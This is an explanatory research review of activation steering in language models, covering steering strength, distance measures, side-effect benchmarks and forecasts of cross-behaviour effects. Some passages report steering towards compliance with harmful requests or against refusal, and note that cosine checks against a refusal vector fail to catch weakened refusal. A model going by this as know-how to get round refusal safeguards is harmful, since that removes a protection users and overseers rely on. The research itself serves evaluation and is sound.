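utility = β′ · D′(m) + b′

Primed symbols are values fitted separately for utility. The table below uses invented values, with D = 1 / (1 + m²/16) for both curves, a preference of (2m − 2)·D, and a utility of 6D − 4. The last column is the product of the two probabilities, which is the chance of a valid answer that shows the target.

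| Strength | D | P(target), if valid | P(valid) | Valid and on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

A steering strength of 2 is more than twice as good overall as a strength of 4, where the model gives a valid answer about a quarter of the time. A researcher who looked only at preference would choose 4.

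At low strengths, D is close to 1 and preference follows the straight line that Bigelow and colleagues found. In this example, preference returns towards b at very high strengths. If b is near zero, that could explain why the answer probabilities in their experiments drifted towards 0.5.

### How well the curves fit

Xu and colleagues tested the formulas on a Gemma model with 9 billion weights and a Qwen model with 7 billion. They tried steering vectors, LoRA and direct changes to one weight matrix, each scaled over a range of strengths. The data covered psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from the benchmark by Wu and colleagues. All three interventions produced similar curves. Preference rose in a straight line near zero strength, then curved and levelled off. Utility was usually highest near zero and fell on both sides.

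The fitted curves explained 83 to 99 percent of the variation in preference and 96 to 99 percent of the variation in utility. These figures are less impressive given that a preference curve has nine adjustable parameters. The exponent p alone allows three different shapes. At high strengths, preference levels off if p is ½, returns towards b if p is larger, and keeps rising if p is smaller.

As a harder test, Xu and colleagues applied the curves fitted to their training questions, unchanged, to test questions. For steering vectors, the preference curves still had an R² between 0.65 and 0.99 in 17 of 18 cases, and the utility curves between 0.96 and 0.99 in 17 of 18. The exceptions were −0.14 and 0.37. The curves for weight changes often failed, with an R² as low as −12. A negative R² means that the curve predicted worse than a flat line at the average. The weight-change curves probably carry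 over less well because the effect of a weight change depends on the input.

Xu and colleagues measured answer probabilities at different steering strengths and inferred D from the shape of the curves. They didn't directly measure the distance between an activation and its normal region. A good fit therefore supports the claim that utility falls smoothly and predictably, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause. A small push sometimes raised utility, and they suggest that an unsteered activation may not lie exactly in the best place.

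The separation between the two measures is useful whatever its cause. Xu and colleagues trained vectors to widen the gap between the two answers while keeping both answers probable. These vectors scored 1.65 in the Gemma model, on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. The best vector trained another way scored 1.56, and a difference-of-means vector scored 1.06. The test had only eight questions per concept, so the lead over the other trained vector is uncertain.

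### Norm and distance as warning signs

Researchers can first check directly whether an activation has left its normal range by measuring its norm, or length. They record the norms at one layer while the model runs on ordinary text, then see whether the norms of the steered activations fall outside that range.

The norm reacts slowly to steering. If a vector d is at right angles to the activation h, then

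‖h + m·d‖ = √(‖h‖² + m²‖d‖²)

If an activation has a norm of 50, adding a perpendicular vector of norm 10 raises it only to about 51, and adding one of norm 50 raises it to about 71. An abnormal norm therefore tends to appear only after a very large push, unless the vector points along the activation.

Shi and colleagues describe a study by Cassano and colleagues (2026) of methods to stop image generators from drawing a chosen concept. Published methods find the concept with a sparse autoencoder and multiply the matching components by a negative number. At the median multiplier, between 44.7 and 100 percent of the activations had norms outside the normal range, depending on the autoencoder. A model judging the images found visual artefacts in 43 to 61 percent of them, compared with 1 or 2 percent for the unmodified generators. Weaker multipliers left some of the concept in place.

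Cassano and colleagues attribute the damage to activations leaving the range seen in training. As evidence, one method's artefact rate fell from 57 to 16 percent when the same components were used only to find the affected parts of an image, which were then replaced. But this repair changed the whole editing procedure, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the norm. The models were also image generators, not language models, and the percentages don't measure how often steered text activations leave their range.

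A better distance takes into account that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose ordinary activations have two numbers with an average of (20, 0). The first has a standard deviation of 10 and the second a standard deviation of 1. A step of length 5 can then have very different consequences:

| Activation | Norm | Standard deviations from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Average, (20, 0) | 20 | 0 |
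| After a step along the first number, (25, 0) | 25 | 0.5 |
| After a step along the second number, (20, 5) | 20.6 | 5 |

The first step leads to a perfectly ordinary activation. The second leads to one that would occur less than once in a million times if the numbers followed a normal distribution, yet it hardly changes the norm. The general formula is the Mahalanobis distance,

distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ))

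where μ is the average activation and C is the covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together.

In a real model, a step like this can barely change the total distance. An ordinary activation with 4,096 numbers is typically about √4,096 = 64 units from the average, because small deviations in thousands of directions add up. Moving it 5 standard deviations in one new direction raises that distance only to about 64.2. The length of the steering step alone, m√(dᵀC⁻¹d), is more informative, and would be 5 in this case.

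Even this distance can give false alarms, because a model may barely use a direction in which its activations barely vary. It can also miss damage. If a researcher replaced the activation for a cake recipe with one from a tax form, its norm and distance would both be normal, but the model would probably stop writing about cake. Both measures compare an activation with those from ordinary text, but a valid answer needs one that suits the prompt.

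### Choosing the least disruptive change

Instead of measuring the damage afterwards, a steering method can try to minimise it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, developed a method called COAST for this purpose. Plain addition fixes the step and accepts whatever activation results. COAST fixes how closely the new activation must align with the target and then looks for the least costly one that does:

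1. Scale the activation h and the target direction d to length one.
2. Choose the alignment a that the new activation x must have with the target, so that d·x = a.
3. Among all activations of length one that meet this condition, find the one with the lowest cost.
4. Scale the result back to the original length.

The cost, which they call collateral damage, is

cost = (x − h)ᵀ S (x − h)

where S is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. Ideally, the cost would be the average squared change along every other feature the model represents. Nobody has a list of these features, so S serves as a substitute. It makes a change expensive in directions where activations are usually large.

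This is nearly the reverse of the Mahalanobis distance. In the two-number example, S would be 500 for the first number (its variance of 100 plus its squared average of 400) and 1 for the second. The penalty for the step to (25, 0) would be 500 times the penalty for the step to (20, 5), although (20, 5) is the abnormal activation. COAST is designed to avoid disturbing directions that the model uses heavily, while the Mahalanobis distance is large for activations unlike any that the later layers normally receive, so an intervention could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

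Nguyen and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B with COAST and plain addition at various strengths, and measured each change by its squared length weighted by S. The correlation between this measure and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. But the measure and the loss of accuracy both grow as steering gets stronger, so almost any measure of strength would correlate strongly with accuracy. Comparing the weighted squared length with the unweighted one would show whether weighting by S helps.

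In the main experiments, the target was compliance with harmful requests. COAST had an accuracy advantage of up to 20 percent over plain addition at the same rate of compliance. It added at most 4 percent to the running time. The more telling comparison is with Slerp, which simply rotates the activation towards the target and keeps its length. This is the solution COAST would find if all directions were equally costly. The table shows averages over all steering strengths, in percent:

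| Model | Compliance, Slerp | Compliance, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |

COAST and Slerp perform almost equally well. Both keep the norm fixed, so most of COAST's advantage over plain addition seems to come from that, and little from the weighting. Nguyen and colleagues think overly large optimisation steps explain the cases where Slerp did better. Averaging over all steering strengths may hide a larger difference at the strengths people would use.

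### How far a model can be steered

The most direct way to find a usable strength is to set a limit on lost ability and look for the strongest effect within it. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for Contrastive Activation Addition. He used four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and seven behaviours, including sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user thinks), refusal and hallucination. The search kept the choice of settings strictly separate from the final test:

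1. Build a vector for each behaviour at every layer.
2. Steer at strengths of −1 and 1 in each layer, then test nine strengths from −2 to 2 in the nine layers around the best one. Choose the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions.
3. At that layer, measure the change in accuracy on three protected benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense).
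4. Keep only the strengths at which the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval stays within the permitted loss on all three. Among these, choose the one with the largest effect on the behaviour.
5. Freeze the layer and strength, and test them on new questions.

Raj calls the result a behaviour-capability frontier. Each permitted loss required 56 searches, one for each combination of four models, seven behaviours and two directions. A search could return a strength of zero, meaning that no steering was acceptable. A frozen setting passed if the behaviour still changed as intended and the loss on each of the three benchmarks stayed within the limit.

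| Permitted loss in accuracy | Searches that found a usable strength | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by nearly the same amount on new questions as during selection, an average of 0.124 compared with 0.125. Settings that failed under the strictest limit usually did so because of a measured loss of ability, though Raj acknowledges that some of these failures may only reflect noise. If steering changed 5 percent of 1,500 answers, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong, accuracy would not change, but the confidence interval would still reach about 1.1 points below zero and the setting would fail.

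As controls, Raj compared each frozen setting with 20 random vectors of equal length and 20 vectors built from shuffled labels. To match the disruption itself, Raj also adjusted the strength of another set of random vectors until they changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did. Average gains for all three controls were between −0.011 and 0.014 in every model, compared with 0.124 overall for the real vectors. However, the real vector beat nearly all of its shuffled versions in only 72.5 percent of the settings.

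The usable range differed between models. The best layers were 11 to 16 of 32 in the Llama and Mistral models, but 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen. With a permitted loss of 3 points, 12 of Qwen's 14 settings passed on new questions, compared with 8 of Mistral's. Under the 1-point limit, Mistral did best. Four of its five nonzero settings passed, while all three of Llama 2's failed. The benchmark that restricted steering most was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and often HellaSwag for the others, so a search that limited losses on only one of them would have allowed too much steering in some models.

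### Damage that multiple choice misses

Raj then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on abilities outside the three benchmarks that the limit covered. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written working, fell by 10.2 points on average. This figure is imprecise because he used only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 settings. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose by 6.6 percent on Wikipedia text.

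Another problem appeared when Raj gave the models 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. A different language model scored each written answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered against it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

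Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering against hallucination made the models hallucinate slightly more, although the same kind of vector had worked on two-choice questions.

Llama 3.1 also failed to finish its answer within 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when steered against refusal, and on 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Raj removed these prompts before scoring, so the table leaves out the clearest cases of over-steering.

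In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues also reported that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. They worked with models of up to 8 billion weights.

The blind spot comes from how these tests compute their scores. Raj's behaviour score uses only the probabilities of the two answer options, rescaled to add up to 1. In Xu and colleagues' terms, it measures preference and cancels out utility. If steering cut the probabilities of both options from 0.45 to 0.01, the score would stay at 0.5. Multiple-choice accuracy has the same weakness, because it depends only on which option ranks highest.

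Steering is also more likely to damage a long answer than a short one. A multiple-choice test measures the model's probabilities at a single position, or over a short text that someone else wrote. A written answer consists of hundreds of tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. If steering gave every token a 1 percent chance of sending the answer off course, a one-token answer would stay on course 99 percent of the time, but a 500-token answer would do so less than 1 percent of the time.

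### Is there a threshold that works for every model?

None of these activation measures has yet produced one. The raw strength m isn't comparable even between vectors, so Raj also reported a relative strength, the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the residual stream at that layer:

relative strength = ‖m·d‖ / average ‖h‖

This measure is the best candidate so far, because it has no units and is easy to compute. Across all 56 settings, it had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the rise in loss on Wikipedia text, but within single models the correlation ranged from 0.56 in Llama 2 to 0.91 in Llama 3.1. Its correlation with lost accuracy on the mathematics problems was only 0.57. Raj concludes that researchers still have to choose the strength separately for each model.

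There is also good reason to doubt that any threshold based on length could work. Raj had to adjust the strength of his random vectors to make them as disruptive as the real ones, so vectors of equal length don't always do equal damage. Azizi and colleagues also found that a small part of a vector can cause much of the harm. A measure that accounts for direction should do better, but the two described here weight directions in nearly opposite ways. Nguyen and colleagues' measure has been compared with accuracy in only one model, and they don't propose a cut-off.

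To test a universal threshold fairly, researchers could set the cut-off on three models and use it to predict where written answers start to fail in a fourth. Until a threshold passes this test, the measures are more useful as warnings calibrated for one model, layer and vector. A researcher could raise the strength in small steps, have the model write full answers at each one, and note the relative strength and distance at which answers first become repetitive, ignore the request or fail to end. Later readings near those values would be a reason to stop and check the text. The researcher would need to recalibrate for a different kind of prompt, since a strength that leaves short factual answers intact may still ruin a long recipe.

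## What else changes when a model is steered

A vector that makes a model favour 450°F for cakes might also make it suggest a hotter oven for roast chicken, write longer answers or refuse fewer harmful requests. These changes can appear even when the steering is far too weak to make the text incoherent. Steering usually adds the same vector whatever the user asks, so its side effects can appear in answers unrelated to baking, whereas an edit to the weights mostly damages facts about the edited subject.

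### Scoring a side effect

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, score each side effect as a difference between two runs on the same prompts:

side effect = unsteered model's result − steered model's result

If steering lowers accuracy on a mathematics test from 70 to 64 percent, the side effect is 6 points. A negative side effect means the steered model did better. Higher scores must mean better performance for this calculation to work, so a rate such as the share of harmful requests the model answers is first subtracted from 1.

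The score means little on its own, because a vector that does nothing has no side effects. Suppose two methods both try to make a model favour 450°F, with these invented results in percentage points:

| Strength | Method A: rise in target answer | Method A: accuracy lost | Method B: rise in target answer | Method B: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 60 | 8 |
| 2 | 40 | 7 | 80 | 14 |
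| 3 | 60 | 15 | 90 | 25 |

Someone who needs a rise of 60 points would lose 15 points of accuracy with method A and only 8 with B, even though A looks four times safer at a strength of 1. Researchers therefore need to test each method at many strengths and compare side effects where the target effects match. When searching for usable strengths, Raj instead fixed the permitted loss and looked for the largest target effect within it.

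### One number for three judgements

AXBENCH, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, instead combines the target effect and two kinds of damage in a single score. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expresses the concept (C), how relevant it is to the user's instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with a concept score of 2, relevance of 1 and fluency of 1 gets an overall score of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, a little below the ordinary average of 1.33. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, so a perfect concept score can't make up for the lack of fluency in an answer that repeats "450" until it runs out of space.

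The best steering method on this scale, ReFT-r1, averaged 0.543, well below prompting. It trains one vector both to detect a concept and to produce it. Wu and colleagues used half of the test instructions to choose the best steering strength for each concept, then scored the method at that strength on the other half. Anyone who wants similar results would have to tune the strength for each new concept.

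The single number doesn't show which part of an answer went wrong. A clumsy answer full of the concept can score 1.2, and so can a fluent answer that scores only 1 for concept and relevance. Averaging over answers loses more information, because a method whose answers are half perfect and half useless averages 1, the same as a method whose answers are all mediocre.

The score also doesn't measure side effects in the sense defined above. A good unsteered answer scores 0 if it doesn't mention the concept, so a steered answer that does mention it can count as a large improvement even if it is worse in every other way. The score doesn't cover mathematics, social bias or refusals.

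### Twenty-three methods compared

Yang and colleagues built a broader test called SteerScope. It has 15 metrics: one for the target concept, eleven for side effects, one for how well the result carries over to other languages and two for how much a method depends on its training data. The side-effect metrics cover:

- relevance and fluency
- knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and following precise instructions
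- truthfulness and two measures of social bias
- answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones

They tested 23 methods, including prompting and finetuning, on the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights. The tests that needed less computation used 500 concepts, and the others used 50. Full finetuning used 20 concepts in every test. They combined the side effects by dividing each by the range of its metric and taking a plain average. A composite of 0.1 means that the eleven metrics fell by an average of 10 percent of their ranges.

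In both models, no activation steering method produced a stronger target effect than a written prompt without also having a larger composite side effect. Another language model wrote the prompt for each concept. For methods with an adjustable strength, side effects generally grew with the target effect.

One of the strongest methods was A-PSR, which learns to imitate the effect of a prompt and adjusts its steering from token to token. It raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 in the larger model and 1.20 in the smaller one, with composite side effects of 0.12 and 0.11 respectively. Methods that learned their vectors through training generally had a better balance between concept score and side effects than difference-of-means and similar methods.

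A-PSR had a stronger effect than the prompt but also did more damage, so the choice between them depends on how much damage is acceptable.

Very different models could also have the same composite of 0.12. One might have fallen by 12 percent of the range on each of the eleven metrics, while another might have gone from perfect to useless at mathematics, which alone adds 0.09, with small losses elsewhere. Some damage could register as an improvement, since a model that writes gibberish gives no usable help with a harmful request. Yang and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed from one metric to another.

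They also checked whether the result depends on weighting the metrics equally, by trying a million random sets of weights. The written prompt counted as unbeaten if no other method, at any strength, had both a stronger target effect and a smaller composite. When every set of weights was equally likely, the prompt was unbeaten in more than 99.8 percent of draws for both models. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, it was unbeaten in 89 percent of draws for the smaller model and 92 percent for the larger. The main conclusion is therefore fairly safe, though someone who cares about only one or two abilities might conclude otherwise.

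Weak steering sometimes improved other abilities. In the smaller Gemma model, some vectors slightly raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The gain seems to come from a connection between the steered concept and the ability, because if any small disturbance helped, the reversed vectors should have helped too.

### Side effects in other languages

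Yang and colleagues fixed each method's strength using English prompts, then gave the models the same prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They measured only concept, relevance and fluency scores. With most methods, the models expressed the concept about as strongly as in English, but their answers were less relevant and less fluent. In the smaller model, the loss of relevance was larger in the other languages for 11 of the 13 methods that worked well enough to compare, and the loss of fluency was larger for 9. In the larger model, the loss of relevance was larger for 14 of 15.

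HyperSteer uses a second network to generate a steering vector from a description of the concept. In the smaller model, it raised the concept score by about the same amount in English (0.79) and in the other languages (0.80). But its side effects, which the concept score doesn't measure, were larger in the other languages. Relevance fell by 0.72, compared with 0.34 in English, and fluency fell by 0.45, compared with 0.16.

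Steering's effect on the target behavior doesn't always carry over so well to a new subject. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either politics or language research and tested each vector on the other subject. In the nine settings where the vector clearly worked on its own subject, the median vector kept 46.5 percent of its effect on the other one.

### How far the comparison reaches

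SteerScope tested two models released in 2024 and used layer 20 for every method that steers at a single layer. That layer was probably a poor choice for the smaller model. In AXBENCH, difference-of-means vectors on the same model scored 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 at layer 10 and 0.509 at layer 20. A-PSR avoids this problem because it acts at every layer.

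A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged concept, relevance and fluency. Wu and colleagues had compared the same judge with five people who each rated 30 answers. The judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, and the people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.57. So the judge was about as reliable as a person, but people didn't agree with each other very closely.

The task favours prompts because the model has to work a concept into answers about something else, and a prompt can contain that instruction. Steering might compare better on a property that is hard to put into words.

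### A map of side effects

SteerScope measures what steering does to a fixed list of abilities. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, asked how steering towards one behaviour changes others. They drew up a list of 67 behaviours, such as giving examples, showing empathy and refusing risky requests, and studied Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion weights and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion. The procedure has four steps:

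1. Build a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts. Keep the vectors that reliably change their own behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 in the three models.
2. For each vector, find the range of strengths at which the text stays coherent. Steer at five strengths within it, on 96 prompts, with four answers per prompt at each strength.
3. Have another language model score every answer for all 67 behaviours, nearly all of them on a scale from 1 to 4.
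4. For each pair of behaviours, fit a straight line to the scores as strength increases.

The slopes fill a table called the cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Multiplying a slope by the width of the strength range gives the total change in score. If the empathy score rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.4 as steering towards giving examples gets stronger, the total change is 0.4.

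Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs tested showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92 points. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

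Many of these effects share a pattern, in which steering tends to make answers either more elaborate, with more examples, explanation and unrequested suggestions, or terser. This pattern accounts for about 64 percent of the variation in each matrix, but about half of the significant effects remained largely intact after the researchers removed it.

The matrix is also asymmetric. In 18 to 26 percent of the pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Nearly all of these pairs kept their signs when the researchers split the prompts in half.

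These results all depend on the judge's scores, which agree closely with a second model's but less clearly with a person's. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 on the answers both scored. One of the researchers also rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and agreement with the judge reached the preset standard of 0.70 for only four of them.

### Why overlapping directions are a poor guide

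Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between two steering vectors only weakly predicted side effects, such as whether steering towards concision also increases refusal. The cosine between the vectors explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects for behaviours left out of the fit, and the best of several corrected versions explained 23 percent.

The cosine similarity between a steering vector and the refusal vector, which others have used as a safety check, did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal. A steering vector at right angles to the refusal vector may still weaken refusal.

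Raj measured the same relationship for seven behaviours in four models, steering at seven depths. The cosine's rank correlation with the effect on the other behaviour was 0.29 with signs included, but only 0.04 when he ignored them. The cosine's sign therefore weakly predicts the direction of the side effect, but its size barely predicts how large the side effect is.

The gradient estimate helps explain why. It predicts the effect on behaviour B from the dot product of A's steering vector, d(A), and the gradient of B's score, g(B). The cosine check uses d(B) in place of g(B). But d(B) records how activations differ between texts with and without the behaviour, while g(B) describes what the rest of the model responds to. Suppose activations have only two numbers, with these values:

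| Behaviour | Steering vector d | Gradient g |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) |

The vectors for behaviours A and B are at right angles, so their cosine is 0, and each one increases its own behaviour. But steering towards A at strength 1 raises B by 0.8, while steering towards B lowers A by 0.5. No measure of similarity could predict both effects, because A is always as similar to B as B is to A.

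This example is linear. In a real model, later layers respond nonlinearly, so the gradient also changes with the prompt and the steering strength. The cosine between two behaviours' vectors can also change from layer to layer. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the same pair of vectors can be nearly at right angles at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

Different behaviours can also affect the same features of an answer. A more elaborate answer has room for examples, caveats and suggestions, so two vectors with nothing in common at the steered layer can both lead to more examples. Length accounted for at most 19 percent of the effects Ong and colleagues measured, so it isn't the only explanation. If the effects came from how the behaviours were defined, behaviours that almost never occur together in ordinary text would be especially likely to affect each other, but they weren't.

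Training can create such a link between unrelated behaviours. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained a Qwen model with 9 billion weights on documents about invented characters, each with two traits. One character loved owls and acacia trees. The researchers then steered the model towards preferring owls and asked about its favourite tree. At the best layer and steering strength, the model chose acacias in 60 percent of its answers. The same steering didn't have this effect on a model that hadn't been trained on the documents.

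To test whether overlap was responsible, the researchers removed the owl vector's component along the acacia vector, which makes the cosine between them zero. The model still chose acacias up to 70 percent of the time. The highest rate fell from 90 to 80 percent for one of the other two characters and from 70 to 60 percent for the other. Each figure is the best result of a search over layers and strengths, so differences of 10 points mean little. The second trait clearly didn't depend on the overlap.

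The same could happen with synthetic documents that implant a fact. If every document about baking cakes at 450°F also described the bakers as rude to customers, steering the model towards the 450°F claim might make it ruder, even if the vectors for the claim and for rudeness were at right angles.

### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats the steered behaviour and the affected one differently. It needs only the steering vector and a sample of the unsteered model's answers, 1,288 to 2,039 depending on the model. Measuring the full matrix took about 128,000 steered answers per model. From the unsteered sample, the researchers fit two things:

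- a matrix W that predicts the activation four or five layers later from the activation at the steered layer
- a linear probe r for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from the later activation

The forecast for the effect of steering towards A on behaviour B is then

forecast = (W · d(A)) · r(B)

W estimates what the steering vector for behaviour A becomes by the later layer, and the probe estimates how much of behaviour B the resulting vector contains. Swapping A and B changes the forecast, so it can capture asymmetric effects. B can also be a behaviour that nobody has managed to steer, because the forecast needs only a probe for it.

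The researchers tested the forecast on behaviours that they had not used to choose its settings and that the probes could detect reliably. The forecast's rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. Noise in the measurements would limit even a perfect forecast to about 0.79 to 0.91. On all 67 behaviours, including those with poor probes, the forecast's correlation was only 0.16 to 0.30.

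The forecast is more useful for predicting whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68 to 78 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign. Although the forecast ranks side effects better than the plain cosine does, there is only weak evidence that it predicts their signs better. The cosine got 66 to 75 percent of signs right on the same kind of test, and the difference wasn't statistically clear in any model.

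The forecast also misses most of the largest effects. The tenth of effects it flagged contained only 18 to 23 percent of the largest measured ones, although it got the sign right for at least 90 percent of those. The size of a side effect depends mostly on which behaviour is affected. A list of the behaviours that usually change most under steering found the largest effects better than the forecast did, but making that list requires the matrix of measured effects.

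The probes seem to be the weak point. When the researchers gave them the actual change in activation from steering instead of W's estimate, the results improved modestly in one model and hardly at all in the others. When they replaced the probes with vectors fitted to the measured side effects of other steered behaviours, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The change in activation therefore contains much more information about side effects than probes trained on ordinary text can detect. Forecasts are best used to decide which behaviours to test first, and a prediction of no change isn't a reason to skip the test.

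### The case for steering

Even if a written prompt does less damage, steering can be useful, partly because its strength is adjustable. A researcher can raise m from 1 to 1.2 and get a slightly stronger effect, while rewording a prompt can change the result unpredictably.

Steering can also have stronger effects than some prompts. Yang and colleagues' results on English prompts cover both the prompt written for each concept and a fixed instruction to include the concept even if it made no sense. The table gives changes on the scale from 0 to 2.

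| Method | Concept gained, 2 billion weights | Relevance lost | Concept gained, 9 billion weights | Relevance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| Fixed instruction | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.45 | 0.51 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 1.41 | 0.20 |

In the smaller model, neither prompt affected the concept nearly as much as A-PSR did. In the larger model, the fixed instruction had a slightly larger effect than A-PSR. The two effects are close enough for a matched comparison, and A-PSR reduced relevance less than half as much as the instruction did. However, A-PSR lowered fluency by 0.10 points, while the instruction didn't lower it.

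Any advantage steering has over prompting may be smaller in current models. In AXBENCH, prompting scored about 0.7 in the smaller Gemma model and 1.07 in the larger one, probably because larger models follow instructions better. Steering methods improved much less in the larger model, and some scored lower.

SteerScope also tested each prompt in only one form, but tested most steering methods at a range of strengths. A fairer test would also vary the strength of the prompts, from "mention this once if it fits" to "bring this into every sentence", and compare the side effects where a prompt and a vector produce the same concept score.
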